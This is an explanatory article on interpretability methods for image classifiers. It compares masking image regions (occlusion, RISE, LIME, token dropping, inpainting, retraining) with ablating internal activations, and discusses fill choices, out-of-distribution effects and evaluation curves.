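# Masking the image versus ablating activations in image models

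## Removing part of an image and removing part of a model

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "bird", to a photograph. It has millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why it labeled a particular photograph a bird. One of the oldest methods in interpretability research, which tries to explain such results, is to remove something and see how the output changes. Researchers can remove part of the picture, for example by painting a grey square over the bird's head, or they can leave the picture whole and disable part of the network, for example by setting the output of one internal unit to zero.

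These habits developed in separate communities with different vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the methods share most of their techniques and differ mainly in what they credit for an output. "Feature attribution" credits pixels, while "component attribution" credits neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The arithmetic is almost identical, and so are several of the ways it can mislead. Understanding them requires a rough picture of how a model turns pixels into a label.

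### From pixels to a score

An image classifier usually takes a colour photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class from these numbers, then uses a formula to convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

A convolutional network processes an image with filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides it across the image, and at each position multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. Each layer has many filters and produces one map, or channel, per filter. The next layer's filters slide over these maps. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in masking experiments, ends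 with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. It averages each map to one number and computes every logit as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages.

Sliding a convolutional filter across an image requires a complete grid of pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a convolutional network cannot skip a missing region. Removing the bird from the image therefore means replacing its pixels with other values.

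*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first divides an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W contains HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches has 196, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix converts into a vector called the patch's token. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, because the tokens don't otherwise include their patches' positions. It also adds a class token at the front, which doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the classifier computes the logits from the class token alone.

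In between, the tokens pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size. Each layer begins with attention, with 12 heads running side by side in ViT-Base. For every token, each head computes a set of weights over all the tokens and outputs the weighted average of their transformed contents. A single attention layer can therefore mix information from opposite corners of the picture, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring cells. An MLP block, a small two-layer network, then processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it, so a token at layer 6 is the sum of its original patch and the contributions of all earlier layers.

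Some newer models also have register tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large, long-trained vision transformers store information about the whole image in the tokens of background patches with little detail. To remedy this, they added a few learned tokens, the registers, right after the patches become tokens, and discarded them at the output. They settled on four registers, and every model in *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the architecture, also has four. A transformer of this type with 196 patches has 201 tokens, because the class token and the four registers don't correspond to any place in the image.

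From here on, a region is a set of pixels or patches, and a component is an internal part of the network: a channel, an attention head, an MLP block, or a token at one layer. A component's activation is the vector it produces for one image.

### Two subtractions

Write f(x) for the logit of the class of interest when the network processes image x. To remove a region R from the input, researchers replace its pixels with some fill value b, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or noise, and run the network again:

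effect of region R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced by b)

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the masked image as z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x′, where x is the original image, the mask z is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace, x′ supplies the replacements, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With a vision transformer, one can also delete the region's tokens without replacing them.

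To ablate a component, researchers leave x alone. They run the network up to the component, overwrite its activation a with some other vector a′, and let the remaining layers compute their results from the replacement:

effect of the component = f(x) − f(x, recomputed with a replaced by a′)

The replacement a′ may be all zeros, the component's average activation over many images, or its activation on another image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the same construction, but averages over many inputs and measures how much the network's error rises instead of how much one logit falls.

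Masking part of an image shows which regions matter to a prediction, while ablating activations shows which components matter. Jain and colleagues illustrate masking with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Masking the owner tests whether the prediction depends on a person being there, and masking the snout tests whether it depends on that part of the dog. If zeroing one attention head lowers the dog logit, that head contributes to the prediction, but the drop doesn't show whether the head responds to the snout, the owner or the grass. Masking the snout likewise doesn't show which heads are involved. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where relying on one method could do harm, in which an input test may show no reliance on a sensitive feature while a component test finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

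Both results also depend on what replaces the removed part. Sarpong and Commey show this with a toy model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁ × x₂, at the input (1, 1). A method that divides the total drop in output among the inputs splits it evenly when the reference point is (0, 0). When the reference point is (1, 0), the method assigns the whole drop to x₂, because x₁ is the same at both points. Both calculations are correct, so x₁'s importance is defined only relative to a chosen reference point.

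### Necessity and sufficiency

Both kinds of removal test whether a part is necessary, meaning whether the output stays the same without it. Testing whether the part is sufficient means keeping it and removing most of the rest. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses two metrics for text classifiers that can also be applied to pixels. "Comprehensiveness" is the fall in the model's confidence after replacing the selected features, and a large fall means that the selection mattered. "Sufficiency" is the fall after replacing everything else, so a small fall is better.

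Applying the two tests to a model's components requires a pair of inputs, one clean and one corrupted. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda describe both directions for language models. Noising inserts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the replaced activations were necessary for it. Denoising inserts activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this restores the behaviour, the inserted activations were sufficient for it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score chatbot answers, also pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency.

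Noising and denoising can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two tiny circuits. In the first, component C is active only if A and B both are. Noising either A or B breaks the output, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. In the second, C is active if either A or B is. Noising A alone does nothing, because B still activates C, and denoising either one restores the output.

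Suppose a classifier labels an image "bird" whenever a beak or a wing is visible. Masking only one of them leaves the logit unchanged, so a researcher who masks one region at a time will wrongly report that neither matters. Something similar happens inside language models, where "backup" attention heads partly take over when researchers ablate the head that normally does a job.

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a late component already contains the results of everything before it. Suppose we copy the class token after the last layer from a run on a bird photograph into a run on a car photograph. The vision transformer must then output "bird", because it computes the logits from that token alone. The token is sufficient, but we learn nothing from this about how the model recognizes birds.

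### Inputs and activations unlike those in training

An input is out of distribution for a model if it does not come from the distribution of the training data, which is the definition Hase and colleagues use. A photograph with a black rectangle in the middle usually qualifies, even if its individual pixel values are common. Similarly, if two features always agree in the training data, an input where they differ is out of distribution even though each value is common by itself. Replacing one feature at a time creates such inputs.

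The same definition applies to activations. A replacement is out of distribution if the component, alone or together with its neighbours, never produced anything like it on training images. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and *reward-lens* labels zero ablation out of distribution by construction. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) likewise describes zero vectors as implausible compared with what registers normally hold. A realistic vector can also be out of distribution in combination with other activations. If we put a head's activation from a photograph of a ship into a run on a photograph of a bird, later layers receive a combination that no single photograph would produce.

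Training does little to determine a model's output on an out-of-distribution input, so the output depends more on other factors, though it isn't necessarily wrong. Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a word is "removed" by replacing it with a mask symbol absent from the training data, the explanation depends on the model's score for that symbol, which depends more on the model's starting weights and training settings than on anything in the data. Similarly, two image classifiers could agree on every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to a grey rectangle.

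### A bird under a grey mask

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a bird logit of 9.0. A researcher covers the bird with grey, and the logit falls to 4.0, a drop of 5.0. As a control, the researcher restores the bird and covers an equal area of background, and the logit falls to 6.5, a drop of 2.5.

The tempting conclusion is that grey paint costs 2.5 wherever it goes, which leaves 2.5 as the true contribution of the bird. Perhaps. Each drop, though, has two possible sources: evidence that the mask hid, and disruption that the mask caused by being there. Jain and colleagues call the disruption missingness bias. So there are two measurements and four unknowns, and many combinations fit equally well:

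| Possible story | Bird evidence lost | Mask's own cost at the bird | Background evidence lost | Mask's own cost at the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mask costs the same anywhere and the background is irrelevant | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| The classifier also uses the branch in the background | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| A mask in the centre disrupts more than one at the edge | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
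| The grey outline still looks like a bird and raises the logit | 6.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Every row adds up to the observed drops of 5.0 and 2.5, so the control can't determine whether the bird's contribution is 1.0 or 6.0. The last row is plausible. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that classifiers retrained on masked images can learn to predict the class from the mask itself.

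Even the table relies on the optimistic assumption that the two effects simply add. When the bird is visible, the strong evidence it provides may hide the effect of the grey. The same grey may dominate once the bird is removed, so an effect measured in one photograph need not be the same in the other.

The control is still useful. If masking the background had caused a drop of 4.9, the researcher would have no grounds for singling out the bird. If the drop had been 0.1, anyone blaming the mask would have to explain why it does harm only over birds. Some recent work improves on this control by choosing the comparison region more carefully. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) black out the area that a radiologist marked as showing a finding and, separately, same-sized areas at the corner of the X-ray and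 at an anatomically matched position. The matched position deals with part of the problem in the third row, but the matched tissue may still contain evidence. They also swap in another patient's whole X-ray, which avoids the grey rectangle but no longer tests a particular place.

Hase and colleagues observe that the cause of the drop is unambiguous for one fixed, trained model, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. This is an objection to splitting the drop at all, since the 5.0 is a fact about that classifier and that grey. The objection seems right, but people can still disagree about what the number means. Someone who hears "the bird contributed 5.0" will assume that it describes what the classifier learned about birds, when part of it may describe an untrained reaction to grey. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) go further in *A Benchmark for Interpretability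 Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and hold that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned in training to treat it that way.

Ablating an activation, like masking part of an image, can do damage in two ways. Li and Janson call these "deletion", the loss of information that the activation carried about the input, and "spoofing", the effect of false or contradictory information that the replacement introduces. Ablating another head as a control has the same problem as in the bird example, because that head has its own function and its replacement may conflict with the rest of the network to a different degree.

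## The case for removing regions from the input image

Researchers who prefer masking the image do so mainly because they know what they have removed. The pixels in a bird's head show the same thing whether ResNet-50 or a vision transformer processes them. With ablation, someone has to work out what attention head 7 of layer 5 does, and the head in that position in another model will do something else. Masking and ablation can both do damage of their own, so that problem alone doesn't settle which to use.

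Masking also requires only the ability to run the model and read its output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls such methods "model-agnostic" and notes that they will also work on future classifiers. Methods that use a network's internals often work only with certain designs. Class Activation Mapping, for example, needs a convolutional network that averages its feature maps just before the classification layer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applied its masking method to an image captioning system without redesigning it. Replacing the class probability with the probability of the next word in the caption produced separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

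Another argument for masking is that it covers every route from a region to the output. The region can influence the output only through its pixels, so changing them affects every channel, head and layer that would have used them. Silencing one channel tests only one route and leaves the others open.

However, removing regions can only show which parts of an image matter to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia covers the whole photograph, so no map of important regions will explain the label.

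### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, moved the square and repeated this across the whole image. This procedure is called occlusion. Since the squares usually overlap, each pixel gets the average effect of all the squares that covered it:

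importance of a pixel = average of [f(x) − f(x with the square in place)] over all squares covering the pixel

For comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64 by 64 square that moves 8 pixels at a time. The square has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224 by 224 image, so a map requires 441 runs of the network, plus one on the unmasked image.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label stays "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible. In their three published examples, the probability of the correct class drops sharply when the square covers the object. They conclude from this that the model locates objects.

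Another of the photographs supports the completeness argument. It shows a car with lettering, and the most strongly activated feature map in layer 5 responds to that lettering. A researcher who looked only at that map would conclude that the classifier relies on the text, but occlusion shows that the output is most sensitive to the wheel.

Zeiler and Fergus also relied on the fixed meaning of regions to compare photographs. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part, such as the left eye, in each, and recorded which of the network's features rose and which fell. If the network represents left eyes in a consistent way, the pattern of rises and falls should be similar for all five dogs. In layer 5, their measure of disagreement was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. By layer 7 the difference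 had almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). Five dogs is a very small sample, but the test was possible only because the researchers knew which pixels showed eyes.

The size of the square matters a great deal. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, studied aerial and satellite images, where a class such as farmland can fill most of the picture. A square smaller than the farmland always leaves some of it visible, so the output may not fall no matter where the square is placed. This is less of a problem in photographs of single objects, where a face or a wheel is often the only one in the picture.

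### Covering many regions at once

Covering a single square also fails on the earlier bird classifier, which needs either a beak or a wing. Two methods deal with this by covering many regions at random and comparing the results.

Petsiuk and colleagues called theirs RISE, for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It defines the importance of a pixel as the model's average output over all the random masks that leave the pixel visible. Nobody can run every possible mask, so RISE estimates the average from N of them:

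S(λ) = 1 / (E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, f is the probability of the class, and Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i keeps the pixel and 0 if it blacks it out. The product f × Mᵢ(λ) counts the output only when the pixel was visible. E[M] is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel, so E[M] × N is roughly how many of the N masks kept it, and dividing by it turns the sum into an average. Equivalently, the map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the output it produced.

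RISE masks regions rather than individual pixels because scattered small changes can swing a classifier's output wildly, and because a 224 by 224 image has 2 to the power 50,176 possible pixel masks, far too many to sample well. It draws a 7 by 7 grid, keeps each cell with probability one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The smooth enlargement creates mask values between 0 and 1, which dim pixels instead of removing them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that interpreting a pixel's score as the "average output when the pixel is visible" is exact only if one ignores the smoothing.

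LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the results of random masking. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar-looking pixels.
2. Make about 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, switch a random selection of superpixels off by painting them over.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
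4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Find the linear formula that best predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels were on.

In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) × (f(z) − w · z′)²

where z is a masked copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for superpixels that are on or off, D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficient of a superpixel is its importance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels in the formula, to 10 in their image examples, so that a person can take in the explanation.

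Suppose the bird classifier outputs 1 if the beak or the wing is visible and 0 otherwise, and ignores the branch. Each of the three parts is visible in half of the masks. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | Beak | Wing | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one part at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| LIME, with equal weights for all copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

RISE gives the branch 0.75 because the classifier outputs 1 for three of the four combinations of beak and wing, and the branch makes no difference. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the average over all masks. LIME splits the credit evenly between beak and wing, but a linear formula can't represent the fact that either one is enough, and its predictions are off by 0.25 for every combination. Its scores also depend on σ. Only copies that hide both beak and wing are informative, and these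 are further from the original than copies that hide one. As σ shrinks, their weight approaches 0 and both scores fall towards 0, which is the score single occlusion gives. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly even close to the original, and suggest reporting how well it fits.

Ribeiro et al. also tested whether LIME's explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled "wolf". Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the superpixels LIME highlighted in the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This was an easy case, because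 the snow was a large, visible region and the classifier used little else. But it is the kind of mistake people most want to catch, and accuracy on similar photographs would not have revealed it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Different methods often give different maps for the same photograph, so researchers need a way to score them. One option is to check whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may label a car partly because of the road beneath it, so a map that correctly highlights the road would lose points. They proposed two scores that use only the model's own output.

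The deletion score tests whether the pixels that an importance map ranks highest are necessary for the model's prediction. The procedure sets pixels to zero in batches, from most to least important, until the image is blank, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map found the pixels that matter, the curve falls early and the area under it is small. The insertion score tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a good map produces a curve that rises early and has a large area under it.

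On ResNet-50, RISE beat the other three methods on both tests. It scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding square, 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME, and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and feature maps. Some of RISE's lead on deletion may come from the test, because RISE looks for pixels that lower the output when blackened, and the deletion test blackens those same pixels. That can't explain its lead on insertion, which uses a blurred background instead of a black one.

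Petsiuk and colleagues explain why they used different fills for the insertion and deletion scores. When pixels are restored onto a plain canvas, an oval restored area may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it has no sharp edges. They rejected blur for deletion because they wanted the output to fall quickly, and a good classifier can guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. But a fill that lowers the output faster doesn't necessarily remove the evidence better.

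The choice of fill can move a method from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues scored eleven methods on a vision transformer with four different fills. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output along a path from a blank image to the real one, had the best insertion score of the eleven with a blurred canvas (0.69) and the worst with the mean colour (0.19), black (0.16) and random values (0.15).

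Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores with every fill, but this may be a poor reason to prefer it. In a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, it had removed pixels scattered all over the image after 50 steps of deletion. The classifier's output had dropped sharply, though a person could still easily see the bird. The map by Englebert and colleagues covered the bird but lowered the output more slowly. Scattered black pixels may disrupt the classifier without removing what it recognized, which is one reason Hooker and colleagues retrain the classifier before they measure anything.

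### What to put in the hole

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and both curves have to replace the removed pixels with something. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a later group used random pixel values. *GLIME* (2023), a study of LIME's stability, lists a black image, a blurred version of the superpixel and the superpixel's average colour as common choices.

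Black is a popular fill for masked regions because its pixel values are zero, and zeros seem like they should contribute nothing. This holds for a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, but Jain and colleagues observe that it fails if the model also adds constants, as most networks do, or if only part of the image is black. Convolutional filters respond to the edge between a black patch and its surroundings, which is itself a strong pattern.

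Klotz and colleagues show that blacking out part of an image can add evidence for a label. Their classifier gave an aerial photograph a score of 0.90 for "agricultural land", and the score rose to 0.99 when they blacked out a rectangle that covered part of the farmland. By the occlusion formula, that farmland counted against the label. When they blacked out most of the picture, the score was still 0.38. In images with more than three colour bands, zero, the value of a blacked-out pixel, may not be a possible measurement. Thermal sensors never record a zero in ordinary operation, and the near-infrared band always contains some radiation.

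Filling a superpixel with its own average colour avoids harsh contrasts, but it can leave the evidence in place. A plain white plate, for example, would still look like a plain white plate. Blur has a similar weakness, because coarse shapes and colours survive it. Random noise destroys the original contents, but its texture hardly ever occurs in photographs.

Any uniform fill also leaves an outline, so no choice of colour can hide a region's shape. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fixed rules for choosing the replacement colour in LIME, including black, the average colour of the whole image, the average colour of neighbouring superpixels and the median colour along the image border. On a photograph of a band-aid, none of the eight made LIME rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel. The paper attributes such failures to replacement colours that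 resemble the original, and to superpixels whose shape reveals what was there. A beige strip with rounded ends still looks like a band-aid, and so may a grey one.

This evidence concerns one photograph at a time, so it doesn't establish how often fills mislead a typical classifier. It does mean that an importance map is incomplete unless the fill is reported with it. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that every attribution method depends on similar assumptions, which researchers should report with the map.

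### Deleting tokens instead of filling them

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because neither its attention layers nor its MLP blocks require a fixed number of tokens. The network runs just as well on 150 as on 197. To remove a region, one can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Convert the patches into tokens and add the position embeddings.
2. Delete the tokens of every patch in the region. Keep the class token, and the register tokens if the model has them.
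3. Run all the layers on the shortened sequence and compute the logits as usual.

The deletion has to come after the position embeddings are added. If the tokens were deleted first and the remaining ones numbered from 1, the patches after the gap would receive the wrong positions. When deletion comes second, each remaining token still encodes its original row and column, and nothing replaces the deleted tokens.

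When we delete a patch's token, each attention head redistributes the token's weight over the remaining tokens. Suppose the class token attends to three patches with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we delete the third. The weights on the other two become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If we had replaced the third patch with a grey one instead, the head would still have given some weight to a token that describes greyness.

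Attention masking is a variant that keeps the sequence at full length. It sets the scores of the removed tokens to minus infinity before a head turns its scores into weights, which makes their weights exactly zero. If this is done in every head of every layer, the class token ends up with the same value as if the tokens had never been there. Masking saves no computation, but it lets images with different numbers of removed patches go through the network in one batch, because all the sequences have the same length. Masking that starts only at a later layer is a different intervention, because the other tokens have already taken in information from the region.

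Removing tokens also avoids the arbitrary choice of a fill colour. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, and then with dropped tokens on a vision transformer. Dropping tokens leaves no colour to vary, so the explanation can't change with it, though it could still be wrong.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used the procedure to find classifiers that rely on watermarks or backgrounds. They delete one patch token at a time, and define the influence of patch k as

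Δₖ = (confidence with all 196 patches) − (confidence without patch k)

They then divide the average influence of the patches outside a box around the object by the average influence of those inside it. A ratio above 1 means the classifier relies more, per patch, on the surroundings than on the object. The measure takes 196 extra runs per image and needs no random sampling. But it suffers badly from the beak-or-wing problem, because a single 16 by 16 patch covers only half a percent of the image and its neighbours usually show the same fur or feathers. Kang and colleagues describe Δₖ as only the first-order part of a patch's contribution, which leaves out effects that appear when several patches are removed together.

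Englebert and colleagues drop half of the 196 patch tokens, run the transformer on the remaining 98, and repeat this for 1,024 different selections. Each patch gets the average output over the selections that included it, as in RISE. When the test filled removed regions with the mean colour, their method scored 0.52 for insertion and 0.10 for deletion on a vision transformer, against 0.46 and 0.16 for RISE. The improvement can't all be attributed to token dropping, because the two methods also choose their masks differently. RISE draws them at random, while Englebert and colleagues derive theirs from clusters in the transformer's own activations, so their masks tend to follow the objects in the picture.

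Token dropping gives up two of the advantages that made masking attractive. It requires access to the model's internals, at least between the patch embedding and the first layer, so someone who can only send images to a company's server can't use it. It also doesn't work on every architecture. Convolutional networks have no tokens to drop, and Englebert and colleagues say their method doesn't directly apply to the Swin transformer, which has a hierarchical design. A researcher comparing ResNet-50 with a vision transformer must therefore either use a fill for both or remove regions differently in each, in which case the removal procedures may be the real source of any difference in the results.

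It is unclear whether a shortened sequence is out of distribution. Kang and colleagues hold that it stays within the model's natural input space, since every remaining token is a real one. But a classifier trained only on complete images has always received all 196 patches, so 98 patches with gaps between them are a new kind of input. Jain and colleagues found that their vision transformer usually kept its prediction when they dropped tokens, which suggests that the change does little harm, though the architecture alone doesn't guarantee this.

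### Painting in something plausible

Inpainting works on any architecture and leaves no visible hole. A generative model fills the masked area with content that fits the rest of the picture, so masking a seal on an ice floe produces a picture of an ice floe.

This has a statistical justification as well as a visual one. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of a model's output when only some of the pixels, the set S, are present:

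- Single reference: f(x_S, x′), where one fixed image x′ fills the gap.
- Marginal: the average of f(x_S, x′) over many reference images x′, regardless of whether they match the visible part.
- Conditional: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average of f over images that agree with x on the visible pixels.

A removed region can be filled with a fixed value such as grey, with pieces of random photographs, or with content that could really appear alongside the visible pixels. If the region is a bird's head, the second method might insert part of a car door or some sky, while the third allows only content that fits the bird's body, the branch and the light. Sarpong and Commey note that the second and third methods agree only if the features are independent of one another, and neighbouring parts of a photograph hardly ever are. The third method's conditional average is the hardest to compute, because no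 dataset has a second photograph with exactly the same visible pixels. An inpainter approximates it by generating the missing part. Each inpainted picture is one sample of the plausible contents, so estimating the average takes several.

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. They studied a detector they had fine-tuned on 1,897 images to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. Of 76 test photographs, 44 contained a detection above their confidence threshold of 0.40. For these, they outlined each seal with a segmentation model and made three kinds of edit.

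In the first experiment, Stable Diffusion replaced the seals with ice or water. The detector then found no seals in 36 of the 44 pictures (82%), and mean confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. The paper describes 0.108 as the mean for the eight pictures where detections persisted, but it is far below the detection threshold and is probably the mean over all 44. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the original seals and put them in 15 new settings, including a desert, an office and a city. Detections disappeared in only 42 of the 660 pictures (6.4%), although the rate on beaches was 31.8%. In the third, they asked Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with boats.

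Removing the seal usually removes the detection and replacing everything else usually doesn't, so the detector mostly depends on the animals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues attribute this to the seals' shape, but removing a seal also removes its colour, texture and shadow, so the experiment can't separate shape from the rest. Some edits also had effects outside the edited area. In one picture, removing a seal raised the detector's confidence in the seal next to it.

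Diffusion is slow. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one high-end graphics processor for 50,000 images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that speed, the 1,000 masked copies for a single LIME explanation would take around 2.4 hours. Lindl and colleagues therefore ruled out diffusion and used LaMa, a smaller network that fills the gap in one pass. Their method, LILI, is LIME with LaMa in place of the fixed colour. It took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.4 for ordinary LIME, and ranked the band-aid first where the eight colour rules had failed.

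LILI's other results are good but modest. Lindl and colleagues scored explanations by cropping the photograph to the important superpixels, enlarging the crop and checking whether the classifier still recognized it, with a penalty for large crops. Over 100 images, LILI's best setting averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63, where lower is better, but the middle half of LILI's scores spanned more than 1.0. LIME was slightly more stable when each explanation was repeated ten times with new random masks, averaging 0.89 to LILI's 0.85 on an agreement measure that is 1 for identical rankings.

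Their evidence for realism was much stronger. They compared masked copies with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the internal features of a classifier. Lower scores mean the sets are more similar. LILI's copies scored 6.7 and LIME's 30.5. DeepFill, an older inpainter, scored 56.5, worse than plain average colours, so inpainting isn't always more realistic than a flat fill. However, the distance doesn't measure whether objects were removed, so an inpainter that perfectly restored every object it was supposed to remove would get an excellent score.

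Inpainting can restore the object that was masked. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips on a branch, LaMa painted three rose hips back, because the segmentation had left thin slivers of red around the edges of the mask. They extended every mask by a few pixels to hide such remnants. An 8-pixel margin removed the rose hips, and the classifier's confidence dropped. On average, though, a 3-pixel margin scored best, and an 8-pixel margin scored slightly worse than no margin at all. A wide margin also cuts into neighbouring superpixels, so the measured effect of removing one superpixel includes part of the effect of removing its neighbours.

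Margins can't solve the problem completely, because an inpainter can also infer an object from legitimate context. Suppose a classifier uses only the beak, and its logit is 9 if there is one and 4 if there isn't. If we mask the beak and leave the rest of the bird visible, a good inpainter will paint a beak 90% of the time, since most birds have one. The average logit is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the beak's measured effect is 0.5, although the classifier uses nothing else. This happens even when the inpainter works correctly, because the conditional average measures how much the beak adds to what the rest of the picture already implies, not which pixels the classifier uses.

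The same effect can make LIME credit a region that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when there is a beak, and an inpainter restores the beak whenever the body is visible. The output is then 1 if the beak or the body is visible and 0 otherwise. As with the beak-or-wing classifier, an equally weighted LIME fit gives 0.5 to each region. Grey paint would give 1 to the beak and 0 to the body if it were neutral for this classifier.

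An inpainter can also add evidence that was not in the photograph. What it paints depends on its training, and LaMa's makers trained it on images of places and celebrity faces, not on the ImageNet photographs that Lindl and colleagues were explaining. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues warn about such biases and about sensitivity to settings such as the random seed, which they held fixed. Two similar-looking replacements for the same seal could lead to no detection in one case and a detection at 0.45 in the other.

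Their boats show how hard it can be to tell the detector's errors from the generator's. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the detector labelled 10 of those 20 as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues infer that the detector confuses the texture and contours of boats with those of seals. But Stable Diffusion had to fit each boat into a seal-shaped mask, which may have given the boats a seal's outline. Running the detector on drone photographs of real boats would distinguish between these explanations.

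## The case for retraining on masked images

Inpainting fills in the masked picture so that it resembles the images the classifier was trained on. Hooker and colleagues instead keep a crude fill and train a new classifier on the masked images. They justify this with an experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph with the mean colour. An ordinary ResNet-50, which labelled 76.68% of intact test photographs correctly, got 0.5% of the damaged ones right. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs with the same damage, reached 63.53% on the damaged test photographs.

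The surviving tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, so the ordinary classifier's collapse in accuracy is poor evidence about which pixels were informative. Randomly removing 90% of the pixels is an extreme case, and a single grey square does less harm, but every deletion curve runs to a blank image and so includes images as strange as these. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a falling score on masked images proves little until the model has been trained on such images.

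### Remove and retrain

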